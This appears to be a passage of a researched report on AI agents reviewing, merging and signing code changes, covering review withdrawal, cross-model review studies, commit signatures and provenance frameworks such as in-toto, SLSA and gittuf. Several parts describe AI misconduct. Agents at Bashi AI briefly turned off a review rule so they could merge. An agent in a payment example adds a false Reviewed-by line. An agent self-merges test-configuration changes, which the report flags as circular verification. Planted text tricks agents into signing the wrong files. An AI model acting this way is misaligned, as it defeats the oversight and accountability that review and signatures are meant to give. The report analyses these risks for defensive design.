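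By July, people no longer reviewed every line of at least one product, Claude Code. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that a human code owner must approve changes to critical parts, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). For changes to the "outer layers", the review agent does the whole review. They did not say whether the agent records an approval or whether the rules for those files don't require one.

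Wu said the team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then stopped requiring human review for files where the agent was "catching 100% of the issues". After an incident, the team adds the pull requests that caused it to a set of tests for the review agent, so that later versions of the agent don't miss the same problems.

This is a more careful way to withdraw human review than doing it all at once, but the 100% can include only issues that somebody found. Once people stop reading the files, the team has to rely on tests, users and incidents to find them.

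Complete human review is hard to imagine at the rate changes are now merged. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At five minutes per change, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people. Anthropic has built its own review system, Antique. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart in which Antique had almost entirely replaced pull requests in the company's main repository by mid-July. GitHub's rules on who may approve a pull request therefore no longer govern most of those changes.

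Anthropic's advice to customers is stricter. In its guide *AI in the PR review loop*, the review agent's findings don't approve or block a change by themselves. The guide recommends a human code owner for every file, as Charlie Labs does, and tells teams to keep the owners' credentials away from agents. Claude may answer comments and push fixes until the pull request is waiting only for the code owner.

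### An agent that may merge only certain files

A much smaller project gives its agent limited authority to merge. Bob is an autonomous coding agent that works mainly in its own repository, which its creator, Erik, oversees. By early March 2026, half of its sessions ended with all remaining work waiting for Erik's review. The agent asked permission to merge some pull requests itself, and Erik replied, "Continue."

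Bob (2026), in *Earning Merge Authority*, describes the script that decides which pull requests qualify. All of these conditions must hold:

- The pull request is in the agent's own repository, the agent wrote it, and it isn't a draft.
- Every changed file matches the patterns for documentation, tests or the test system's configuration.
- No changed file is on a list of sensitive paths, which covers the agent's instructions, its core settings and stored passwords.
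- All tests pass.
- Greptile, an automated review service, has completed its review.

A monitoring program runs every ten minutes, merges any changes that qualify, and records each merge in a log that Erik can read. Changes to production code in shared repositories still need review by a person.

This self-certification is honest, and a reader of the history can look up the rule. The file types are a weak point, though, because letting the agent merge changes to the test system's configuration risks circular verification, and a weakened test can merge before the code it should have caught. The script requires Greptile to finish its review, but the published conditions don't require a favourable result. The script also restrains the agent only if the agent's account can't merge another way.

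The agent reported no bad merges and a fall in blocked sessions from 50% to 20%. But it published the article on 10 March, the same day it activated the system, so the absence of bad merges is almost no evidence that the system is safe. A starting list limited to documentation would be safer, provided it excludes any text that agents treat as instructions.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

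In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) calls for agent review to become normal practice. He argues that agents can already serve every purpose of human review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing a consistent style and explaining changes to the rest of the team. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on reviews. He also cites an analysis at Microsoft in which reviewers rarely caught deep errors in logic and mostly made code easier to maintain.

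Monperrus considers it a dead end to have agents write the code and people review it. The code usually looks plausible and passes its tests, and reading it properly takes effort, so people end up approving it as a formality. Vercel's rubber-stamped approvals fit this description. The review queue also grows as agents write faster. Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and involve a person when the agent is uncertain or the risk passes a set threshold. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. The retry limit would probably be one of his exceptions.

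Monperrus's criticism of human review is stronger than his case for replacing it with agents. If tired reviewers miss subtle errors, a company shouldn't rely on them, but this doesn't show that agents catch those errors. He presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence concerns agents that fix known problems, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported.

He also accepts that agent review has a new weakness, because text hidden in a submitted change could instruct the reviewing agent to approve it. He knows of no complete defence. A team can use an agent's comments without letting it approve changes, as some kernel maintainers did with Sashiko, but this doesn't save the human time he wants to save.

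### Four kinds of independence

Monperrus's proposal depends on the reviewing agent being independent, which can mean several things:

- **Account:** the reviewer acts through a login that the author cannot use. This is the only kind that a platform can easily check.
- **Context:** the reviewer starts without the conversation in which the author produced the change, so it doesn't inherit the author's reasoning.
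- **Model:** a different AI model does the review, usually one from another company.
- **Interest:** whoever controls the reviewer does not mainly want the change to merge, and has some reason to object to a bad one.

A reviewing agent can share more or less of the author's context. Suppose the agent that raised the retry limit assumed that the bank ignores repeated requests. A reviewer that reads this assumption in the author's notes may accept it, but one that sees only the changed digit can't tell whether the developer asked for six. The reviewer should have the original request without the author's defence of the result. In an example from Anthropic, a review agent notices that a page requests data from an older system too often, which it can do only because it has read the project's plan.

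How much a second review adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 1%. If they always miss the same changes, both will miss 10%, as with a single reviewer.

### Measurements of a second model's review

Two experiments from 2026 compared models reviewing their own output with models reviewing another model's. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work: ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all 30 pieces. It then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new session. GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 also reviewed them.

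A new session made little difference by itself. The model's F1, a score that rewards both finding errors and avoiding false reports, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.4 did about as well as Claude in a new session, and the smallest Gemini model did no better.

Combining models helped more. One review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models. On the code modules alone, Claude in a new session scored highest.

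When the same model repeated a review, the two reviews shared only 52% of their findings on average, which is hard to reconcile with Monperrus's description of agent reviews as "deterministic".

Song discarded 30 of the 900 sessions because it was unclear whether they contained a model's unedited reviews. In those sessions, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. An agent session also transcribed the other records of Claude's reviews without keeping the raw output, so the figures for Claude are less reliable than those for the other models. A pipeline that keeps only an agent's summary of a review has the same problem, because nobody can check the summary against the original.

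*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 programming contest problems. One of two models wrote a solution, then either the same model or the other could correct it without running it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
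| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's reviews greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but the results were close to what Claude achieved alone, so Claude may have been solving the problems itself as much as checking the drafts. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three failing programs but broke 13 working ones. GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts considerably when it reviewed them, so a second look by the same model can help.

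Contest problems are short and have definite answers, unlike most changes to a company's software. These reviewers also rewrote the program instead of approving or rejecting it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test closer to a gate's approve-or-reject decision, in which 12 models judged matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. But they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model.

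A false rejection wastes time, and in a loop like the OpenAI team's it also leads to another edit of correct code. The results for GPT-5.5 show that such edits can break working code. Requiring several agents to agree, which is Monperrus's main remedy for missed defects, makes false rejections more common. If three reviewers each independently reject 20% of correct changes, 49% of correct changes will fail to get unanimous approval.

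Simple favouritism seems to be a smaller problem. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but two other models judging the same pairs also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the preference was for documented code, and no significant preference remained once the researchers made the style uniform. Reviewers from different companies may therefore favour the same mistake if it is well presented. Song cites another reason for caution, an analysis of over 350 models based mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

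### Accountability and the outside check

The PCI Security Standards Council and the kernel developer Ryabitsev both raised an objection about accountability that more accurate agents would not resolve. If an agent's approval lets a harmful change through, the team still needs to know which person is accountable.

Monperrus replies that ethical scrutiny belongs in planning software and monitoring it after release, not in reviewing each change. This is partly right, since a person can accept responsibility for software without reading every line. The developer who directed the agent could do so, much as a kernel contributor does with Signed-off-by, and an auditor would then know who is responsible. But that developer asked for the change and presumably wants it merged, so separation of duties still requires a second party.

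The OpenAI team's project has very little outside checking before a merge. Codex wrote the product, its tests, the configuration that runs the tests and the review comments. The engineers set the goals and checked outcomes, and users reported bugs. Users are good at noticing a broken button but much less likely to notice that a program writes their personal data to a log. A sceptical reviewer from another team might have caught that.

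None of the experiments here measures how a stake in the outcome affects review, because the reviewers in Song's comparison and on the contest problems had nothing to gain from a merge. In a company, even if the reviewing agent runs on a different model, the same manager may want the feature released, write the agent's instructions and decide which of its objections to ignore.

Agarwal and colleagues come to a related conclusion from 3,100 blog articles and forum threads about code review. They propose that the team's expertise and the way it organises reviews determine whether software gets better or worse, rather than AI itself. This theory draws on practitioners' opinions, some of which may be AI-generated, and still needs testing. It fits the difference between Anthropic's gradual withdrawal of human review and a team that simply stops reviewing code.

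### Which kinds of independence each practice provides

| Practice | Account | Context | Model | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rereads its change in the same session | No | No | No | No |
| The OpenAI team's review loop | Not reported | Probably, for the reviews by other agents | No, Codex throughout | No, the same team directs authors and reviewers |
| Anthropic's agent review of outer layers | Yes, a review bot | Yes, separate agents review each change | No, when Claude wrote the change | Limited, since one company runs both |
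| Bob's own merges | Only for Greptile's review | Only for Greptile's review | Not reported | Greptile is a separate company, but the agent's side decides what merges |
| Agent approvals through Bashi's lead account | Yes | Yes, since the changes came from the engineers' computers | Not reported | Limited, since Manji managed the engineers and directed the sessions |
| Approval by a human code owner | Yes, if agents can't use the login | Yes, unless the owner relies on the author's summary | A person decides | Yes, if the owner answers for that part of the code |

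A team can inexpensively give the reviewer a context independent of the author's by starting it in a new session with the original request. Using a second model costs more and may make the result worse, so the team should test that pair of models on the team's past changes, including correct ones.

Keeping the reviewer independent of the developer's interests requires an organisational decision. For the payment function, the online shop could put someone outside the payment team in charge of the reviewing agent's instructions and let only that person overrule the agent's objections. The agent would still do most of the reading, but the developer who wanted fewer failed payments could no longer decide alone that six retries were safe.

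## What a signature on a commit or an approval proves

Most of the approval markers described so far depend on who can use an account, whereas a digital signature depends on who can use a cryptographic key. A signature is better evidence of who acted than an account name if the team keeps the key where its agents can't use it. An agent that can use the key can produce signatures as valid as a person's.

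### How a digital signature works

A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a mathematically related public key, which anyone may have. In practice, nobody can work out the private key from the public one. To sign a commit, a program computes a hash of the contents and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the contents. The check fails if any character has changed or if someone signed with a different private key.

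A valid signature proves that the contents have not changed since they were signed and that the signer could use the private key. It does not prove who the signer was. In an example in Git's manual, the checking program reports a good signature from "Eris Discordia", then warns that there is "no indication that the signature belongs to the owner". GitHub users add their public keys to their accounts, which links each key to an account but not necessarily to one person.

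### The names in a commit are free text

Every commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who put it into the repository. Git takes both names from settings on the user's computer and checks neither. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) describes the author field as free text that the committer typed. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) reports that GitHub attributes a commit to the account with the author's email address without verifying the connection. The paper cites a 2021 attack in which malicious commits reached the source code of the programming language PHP under the names of its real developers.

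False names can also appear by accident. *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions* (Corbet, 2025) describes a case from 31 May 2025, when the kernel developer Kees Cook asked Linus Torvalds to merge four small security fixes. Torvalds noticed that Cook's repository also contained copies of Torvalds's own commits, with the same code but different IDs. The copies named Torvalds as the committer, although he had not made them. Torvalds suspected malice, and at his request Konstantin Ryabitsev disabled Cook's account on kernel.org, where most maintainers keep their repositories.

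Cook retraced his steps and reproduced the problem with b4, the tool that collects trailers from the mailing list. He had been trying to add an Acked-by line to an existing commit, which means replacing that commit and every later one built on it. b4 displayed a warning that it was about to modify 39 commits, but Cook missed it and confirmed the operation. Ryabitsev was convinced that Cook had meant no harm and restored the account. Torvalds merged a corrected version of the request on 1 June.

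Torvalds said that naming somebody else as the author is normal because it gives credit, but naming somebody else as the committer is "lying". At his request, Ryabitsev agreed to make b4 refuse to rewrite commits that name a different committer, though Git itself still accepts any name.

If Torvalds had signed the original commits, the copies would have been easier to recognise, because his signatures would not have been valid on them. Git's commit signature covers the files, the parent commit's ID, the author and committer names, the dates and the message. The copies could still have been unsigned, so signing only helps readers who know that the real commits should have a signature.

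### Three kinds of signing key

The key may belong to the developer, to the platform or to a temporary certificate.

| Key | When it signs | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own key | When someone or something commits on a computer with access to the key | The signer could use the developer's key |
| GitHub's key | When an account makes a commit on GitHub's website | GitHub created the commit for a logged-in account |
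| A temporary key with a certificate | After a login through Sigstore, a free signing service | The signer could log in under the identity on the certificate |

Few people sign commits with a key of their own. Mockus examined 5.87 billion commits from public repositories and found signatures on 17.6%. GitHub had used its key for website commits to sign for 30.4 million author names. About half of all authors had only signatures made with platform or other shared keys, and 0.74% had signed with a personal key. In 60 popular projects, Sharma and Kancherla found that about 10% of commits had a signature GitHub could verify, excluding commits made by bots or on GitHub's website. The share ranged from under 3% in machine-learning projects to 28% in security projects.

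A key that looks personal may also have more than one user. Mockus found 32,192 cases in which the same key was used to sign under two names that an existing database treated as different people. In 72% of these, nothing in the names or email addresses suggested that they belonged to one person, and Mockus concludes that two people were sharing a key.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) lists the steps for signing a file, and Sigstore's tool for commits, gitsign, follows much the same sequence:

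1. The tool creates a temporary key pair.
2. It obtains a token from a login provider, such as Google or GitHub, usually after the developer logs in through a browser.
3. It sends the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service, with proof that it has the private key.
4. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the public key to the login for a short time.
5. The tool signs the contents.
6. It publishes a record in Rekor, a public log, so that others can later confirm that the certificate was valid at the time.

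Gitsign does not always need a person to log in for each signature. Chainguard explains that inside GitHub Actions, gitsign uses a token that GitHub supplies automatically, so a workflow can sign under its own identity. Sigstore's *Gitsign* describes an optional cache that lets developers log in only once every ten minutes. An agent with access to the cache could sign more commits during that time without another login.

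Whoever checks the signature has to specify whose signature they expect, which is why Sigstore recommends its own verification command. Git's standard command confirms that the commit is intact and that Sigstore's log, Rekor, has a record of it, but it doesn't check who put the record there. A release script that used the standard command could accept a valid signature from a stranger.

### What GitHub's "Verified" badge means

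GitHub marks a commit "Verified" if it has successfully checked the commit's signature, but the badge doesn't mean that anyone reviewed the code. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* also distinguishes signing a commit from signing off on it.

If the agent in the payment example signed its commit with the developer's key, the signature would cover the whole message, including the false Reviewed-by line, and the commit could appear as Verified. The signature would prove that the signer had access to the developer's key. It would not prove that the colleague reviewed the commit, because the colleague never signed anything.

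The author named on a Verified commit may not be the person who signed it. If a user turns on "vigilant mode", GitHub marks a commit "Partially verified" when it names that user as an author but someone else signed it. GitHub says such a signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author". The mode is off by default, and without it the same commit appears as Verified.

A commit can also keep its Verified badge after its signing key is revoked. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) explains that, since December 2024, GitHub has checked each signature once and kept the result permanently. This is useful when employees leave or replace their keys, because their old commits stay Verified. But if a team revokes a stolen key, the thief's already verified commits keep the badge too. To identify them, the team has to compare commit dates with the date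 of the theft.

GitHub shows commits signed with gitsign as "Unverified" because it doesn't recognise Sigstore's certificate authority, and because an ordinary check treats the short-lived certificates as expired. A missing "Verified" badge therefore doesn't always mean the evidence is weaker.

Administrators can block unsigned commits from a branch. A team at the UK Ministry of Justice does this for protected branches and tells developers in *Signed Commits Enforcement* that signatures verify that "a trusted contributor" created each commit. That is true only if no other person or program can use the contributor's key.

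### How coding agents' commits are signed

Copilot's cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026. Until then, it could not work in repositories that required signatures, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). A team that relied on the signature rule to keep Copilot out would have lost that protection without changing any settings.

Cursor's cloud agents also sign every commit, using a key that Cursor keeps in a hardware security module, a device for storing keys. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says the badge lets a team confirm that a commit came from Cursor. This signature is more informative than one made with a developer's key because it identifies the service that produced the commit. Copilot's commits also link to the session's logs, which reviewers can use to look up what the agent did. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session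 logs* (2026) announced this feature in March.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* says that in cloud sessions on Anthropic's infrastructure, signing keys stay outside the isolated machine where the agent works. The agent therefore cannot copy the keys, but it can still act in the user's name. For example, its replies to review comments appear under the user's GitHub account, with a label saying that Claude Code wrote them. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger automation that responds to comments, and suggests turning the feature off where a comment can deploy something. A program that reads only the account name and the command in a comment would miss the label.

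An agent on a developer's computer may use the developer's signing key. If Git is set to sign every commit automatically, the agent's commits are signed with the same key as the developer's, so a rule that requires signatures can't distinguish them.

### Where to keep the key

| Where the key is | Can the agent copy it? | Can the agent sign without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| An unprotected file on the agent's machine | Yes | Yes |
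| A separate program or security chip on that machine | No | Yes, while the key is unlocked for it |
| A security key that needs a touch for each signature | No | No, but the person may not see what they are signing |
| A separate device that displays the action | No | No, if the agent cannot control the device |

1Password, a password manager, can sign commits without the private key ever leaving the program. This prevents theft of the key, but a signing request from an agent may look the same as one from the developer.

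Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested whether three models could be tricked into signing the wrong file with a key they could use but not read. The main tests used software that imitates a hardware keystore. Text planted in the documents told the agent to sign a different file from the one the user wanted. With no further checks, the agents signed the wrong file in 16 of 72 trials.

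The researchers then had the user register the hash of the intended file before the agent read anything. The system refused to sign any other contents, and the agents never signed the wrong file in 72 trials. This works when a person has already approved an exact change and only wants the agent to commit it. If the agent still has to write the code, there is no hash to register, so the system asks a person instead. The researchers also tried using a language model to judge whether each request matched the user's intent, but it missed plausible substitutions, so they don't rely on it.

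A touch requirement forces a person to take part in each signature. However, most security keys have no screen, so the person has to rely on the computer to show what they are signing. If an agent and a developer both request signatures on the same computer, the developer might touch the key for the wrong request.

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes moving the decision to another device. The design uses passkeys, login keys that a person confirms with a gesture such as a fingerprint scan. The person first signs a mandate that lists what the agent may do, where and until when, and which actions need fresh approval. When the agent requests one of those actions, a program outside the agent's control sends a summary to the person's phone. The person's signature covers that exact action and a one-time code from the service, so the agent cannot reuse the signature.

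The payment team could let its agent commit and open pull requests under a mandate but require fresh approval for each merge into the main branch. Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so there are no measurements of how well it works. The system also protects only services that check for these signatures. An agent that still has a GitHub login with permission to merge can do so without approval from the phone.

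### When the person confirms without reading

A signature from a separate device is useful even if the signer did not read the change. It shows that the agent did not approve the change alone, and that someone with the device confirmed a particular version. The team knows whom to ask about the change, and the signer can't easily claim that an agent used their login. But the signature isn't evidence that the signer judged the code to be sound.

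Cook, an experienced developer, missed a warning about 39 commits when he expected a routine operation. Frequent approval requests make such mistakes more likely. Sambrook and Sovio describe approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests start approving them without scrutiny, and Ganesan lists it as an open problem. Both designs are meant to produce fewer requests, by checking a hash registered in advance or asking only about certain actions.

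The text on the device's display also matters. A team lead learns almost nothing from "Merge pull request 42?", but "Payment retry limit: 2 → 6" might lead them to ask the right question. No summary can do this reliably for a pull request as large as the 922-line one at Bashi AI, so the person approving a large change needs to read the code on a full-size screen first and use the device only to confirm which version they read.

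### What a signed approval must contain

A commit signature comes from whoever made the commit, so it cannot serve as a second party's approval. If someone merges a change on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the merge commit with its own key and shows it as Verified, whether or not anyone read the code.

GitHub's approving reviews have no signature from the reviewer. For a signed approval, the reviewer's key would have to sign a statement with at least these parts:

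| Part | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Approver | The key must belong to one person whom the team allows to approve |
| Exact commit | The full commit ID stops anyone from using the approval for different code |
| Target branch | Someone could otherwise use an approval for a test branch to release the code |
| Time | An auditor can check that the approval came before the merge and while the key was valid |
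| Meaning | "I read the code" is a different statement from "this may be released" |

The program that checks the approval also needs a list of accepted approvers and their keys. The agent must not be able to edit that list, or it could add a key of its own.

People normally use Git's signed tags to mark releases, but the tags could also record approvals. A signed tag contains a commit's ID, the signer's name, the time and a message, which could state the target branch and what the approval means. When someone merges a signed tag, Git copies the whole tag into the merge commit, so the approval stays in the history. The time comes from the signer's computer and may be wrong, but gitsign can add a timestamp from an independent service. Specialised formats for signed statements, such as in-toto's, are easier for programs to read than a free-text message.

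### Signatures that break when the code moves

A signature that names an exact commit is no longer valid for the code once someone rewrites that commit as a new one. This was one reason a proposal for the Linux kernel failed in April 2026. Morrison, in *[PATCH] Documentation*, suggested an optional trailer called Acted-By, which would give the person behind a commit a stable name even if they changed employers or email addresses. The trailer was only text, but it was part of a larger scheme, described in a separate draft, that included signatures.

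Those signatures covered the tree, Git's record of all the files in a commit. In principle, a signature on the tree stays valid through more edits than one on the whole commit, because the tree doesn't change if someone edits only the commit message or author names. According to the draft, the tree's hash would also stay the same when developers moved a commit to a new starting point.

Ryabitsev objected that this would not work for the kernel. A maintainer applies emailed patches to a copy of the code that usually contains other people's recent work. The files then differ from the set the contributor signed, so the signature almost certainly fails, even if the maintainer applied the change exactly as sent. He also expected maintainers to reject trailers that people couldn't read without special tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman asked who wanted the new trailer. Morrison accepted that the signatures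 would fail for most kernel patches and withdrew the proposal on 22 April.

GitHub has a similar limitation with its "Rebase and merge" option, which adds modified copies of the commits to the target branch. GitHub can't sign these copies for the developers because it doesn't have their private keys, so the copies have no verified signature. GitHub suggests rebasing and merging on a developer's own computer instead, where the developer can sign the new commits.

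A team that rewrites commits when merging can prepare the final version first and ask the approver to sign that. If the approver has already signed an earlier version, a program outside the agent's control can check that the final files are identical to the signed ones. If other people's work has changed the files since the approver signed, the approver has to review them again.

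## Provenance records that carry review evidence to release

A signed approval protects a release only if the program that deploys the code checks for it. In the payment example, the deployment script looked only for a closed ticket. It could instead have required signed evidence of who wrote the change, who reviewed it and which machine built it.

Review evidence consists of attestations, which are signed, machine-readable statements about a piece of code or a step performed on it. Together, attestations can establish a program's provenance, a verifiable record of where the code came from and what happened to it. A release gate checks the attestations, not labels or ticket text, against a policy and stops the release if one is missing, has the wrong signature or describes different code.

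### How in-toto connects the steps

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, introduced a framework of the same name, whose attestation format many other security tools now use. It involves three parties:

- The project owner writes and signs a layout, which lists the steps and who may perform each one.
- The people or programs that perform the steps each sign a record of what they did.
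- The client, which may be a user's computer or a deployment gate, checks the records against the layout.

The layout has an expiry date and lists, for each step, the permitted keys, the minimum number of signed records and rules about which files may go in and come out. Each step's record contains hashes of its input and output files, the command that ran and the result.

An in-toto layout can require the files entering a step to have the same hashes as the files that left the previous step. Without this check, someone could replace the files between steps even if each step were signed. The paper cites an attack on Linux Mint in which hackers sent users to a modified disk image even though every package in it was signed.

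### A payment change in three steps

Suppose the online shop gives its coding agent a key of its own and writes this layout:

| Step | Whose key may sign | Files that go in | Files that come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The coding agent's | The current main branch | The changed source code |
| Review | Either of two engineers', which the agent cannot use | The output of the edit step | None |
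| Build | The build server's | The output of the edit step | The packaged program |

Before releasing the program, the gate does the following:

1. It checks that the project owner signed the layout and that the layout has not expired.
2. For each step, it discards records with an invalid signature or a key the layout does not allow, then checks that enough records remain.
3. It checks that the files reviewed and the files built have the same hashes as the output of the edit step.
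4. It runs any extra inspections in the layout, such as unpacking the program to look for unexpected files.

The agent's false Reviewed-by trailer would have no effect here. If the agent signed the review itself, the gate would discard the record because the agent's key is not on the list for that step. If the agent changed the retry limit again after the review, the hashes would no longer match.

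In this layout the reviewer's key always differs from the author's because no key is on both lists. In most teams, though, engineers both write and review code. If the shop put both engineers' keys on both lists, one engineer could sign both steps, because the step definitions in the 2019 paper have no rule comparing the signers of different steps. The shop could require two signed reviews, so that at least one comes from someone other than the author. It could also add an inspection that compares the signers.

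A stolen key may do less damage under in-toto than elsewhere. Someone with only a reviewer's key can produce what Torres-Arias and colleagues call a "fake-check", a false record of a step that creates no files. Their example is forged test results, but a review can be forged the same way. The thief still cannot insert code, because the build must match the edit. However, an agent that writes the code and can also use a reviewer's key can forge the review of its own work without further help. The framework's full guarantees assume that developers' computers are not compromised and that no developer is malicious.

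### A deployment gate that refuses unattested builds

The security company Control Plane used in-toto for kubesec, a tool that checks Kubernetes configurations. The kubesec pipeline produces container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Before Kubernetes starts a new image, an admission controller retrieves the in-toto records and admits the image only if permitted machines performed every step and handled the files as the layout requires.

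Datadog, which sells monitoring software, extends the check to its customers' computers. A developer signs the source code of a release with a hardware key, and the build system signs the packages. The customer's installation program confirms that a package contains exactly the source code the developer signed. This protects customers if someone takes over the build system. But the published layout has no review step, so it shows which developer's key released the code but not whether a second person read it.

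In-toto added moderate overhead at Datadog. Its files took up about 19% of the package repository, and checking them added less than 0.6 seconds to an installation. Torres-Arias and colleagues also examined 30 attacks on software supply chains from 2010 to early 2019. They estimated that Control Plane's setup would have prevented 83% of them and Datadog's all of them. These are the designers' own retrospective estimates. In 23 of the 30 cases the attackers had not compromised a signing key, so the results apply less to an agent that already works with a developer's credentials.

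A team can use in-toto and still leave out the evidence it needs. CNCF TAG Security's *in-toto security self-assessment* says teams can use the framework to confirm that code review took place, but that its guarantees are "heavily dependent on the deployment's practices".

### The levels of the SLSA source track

Each in-toto project defines its own steps, so an outsider has to study the project's layout to learn what a successful check means. SLSA defines standard levels that outsiders can compare. SLSA 1.2 added the source track, which covers how code enters a repository.

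| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation keeps its code in a version control system |
| 2 | Nobody can rewrite a branch's history, and the platform issues evidence of who changed it and when |
| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on chosen branches |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch |

The fourth level was disputed. In April 2025, SLSA (2025) called two-party review "a controversial topic" in its community and said it had deferred it. SLSA had a proof-of-concept tool for the source track, but the tool still needed work before it would be safe and easy to use.

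An organisation can meet Level 4 by having one trusted person upload a change and another review it, or by having two trusted persons review it. A trusted person must be human, so if an agent uploads a change under its own account, two people have to review it. This avoids the problem on GitHub, where giving an agent its own account can reduce the number of people involved from two to one.

If the agent uploads through a developer's account, however, the platform records a trusted person as the uploader, and one review is enough. A team that gives its agent a separate identity therefore has to do more reviewing than a team that lets its agent use a person's login. To apply Level 4 fairly, an assessor needs to ask how agents upload their work.

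Under Level 4, an approval also applies only to a particular context, such as one branch of one repository. Moving reviewed code to another branch normally requires a new review, although SLSA exempts well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a release branch.

### What the platform attests and how to check it

Under SLSA, the platform has to provide two kinds of attestation. One of them, source provenance, contains the detailed evidence, such as who reviewed a change, how they logged in and which tests ran. The platform can choose the format, but it has to create the provenance when the branch changes, not reconstruct it later.

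The second kind, a verification summary, has a standard format and gives the level that a particular commit has reached. Someone who wants to use the code can check the summary without reading all the evidence behind it:

1. Does the signature belong to a verifier they trust?
2. Does the summary name the commit they are about to use?
3. Does it name the expected repository and, if it lists branches, the expected branch?
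4. Is the result "PASSED", and is the level high enough?

A commit without a summary counts as Level 0. The specification's list of permitted values for the summary ends at Level 3, so a platform that followed the list literally could not report that a commit had reached Level 4.

SLSA's continuity rules would have been useful at Bashi AI, where agents briefly suspended the review rule to merge changes. Any commit that enters a branch while a rule is off interrupts the rule's continuity, and the organisation must re-establish it from a later commit. The platform's evidence should show the interruption. The standard summary does not include how long a rule has been in force, though SLSA lists this as a possible addition. A consumer could therefore see the same level the day after an interruption as after a year without one.

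### Whether an AI agent can be a trusted robot

SLSA's source track does not mention AI agents. The closest category is the trusted robot, defined as automation whose "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced". A trusted robot may have a standing exception to two-party review.

This definition suits a conventional program that updates dependencies, because the program's code largely determines what it does. A coding agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt and on files such as AGENTS.md, so a developer who controls the prompt can steer the agent without changing its code. The definition might still cover such an agent if read literally, but that would defeat its apparent purpose of stopping one person from using a robot to bypass the second reviewer. An organisation that grants the exception should at least require a second person to approve changes to the agent's instructions.

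The standard summary has no field for such exceptions, but organisations can add their own properties to it. A company could use one to label commits that only an agent had reviewed, though outsiders would need the company to explain the label.

TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a system that deals directly with AI-written code. It turns a plain-language request into a specification with automated checks, writes or changes the code, and runs the checks. If they pass, it signs an attestation of how it produced the result. A configurable number of people must approve the change before it merges, so the agent cannot merge its own work. The agent's instructions are in a versioned file, which people can review like code. Human approval is the main outside control because the agent's own system writes the specification and the checks.

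### How gittuf reduces trust in the hosting platform

A SLSA summary is only as reliable as the platform that issues it. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, point out that users cannot independently check whether a platform such as GitHub enforced its rules. They also warn that one privileged user can turn off a rule, make a change and turn the rule back on, much as Bashi's agents did.

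Their system, gittuf, stores the rules and approvals in the Git repository itself, signed by the people responsible for them. It works alongside existing platforms and has three main parts:

- **The policy** lists whose keys may change each branch or folder and how many people must agree. A set number of repository owners must sign any change to the top-level rules, so no single administrator has to be able to weaken them.
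- **The activity log** records each update to a branch, each approval and each policy change. Every entry has a signature and depends on the entries before it, so other users' copies reveal if someone removes or reorders one.
- **The approvals** are signed attestations, which gittuf stores in the in-toto format.

An approval names the branch, its commit before the change and the hash of all the files after the change. If the policy requires two of three developers, one signs the approval and another uploads the change and signs the log entry. The approval includes the earlier commit so that no one can reuse an old approval to return the branch to an outdated state. But if another change reaches the branch first, the approval no longer matches and the reviewer has to approve again. On a busy branch, reviewers could have to do this many times, as they do when GitHub dismisses approvals because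 a diff changed.

Each user's computer checks new log entries against the policy that was in force at the time. If it finds a violation, a user with permission to upload can restore the branch to its last valid state, and the log records the correction. The check often detects a bad change only after it has arrived, but a deployment program that runs the same check can still refuse to release the code.

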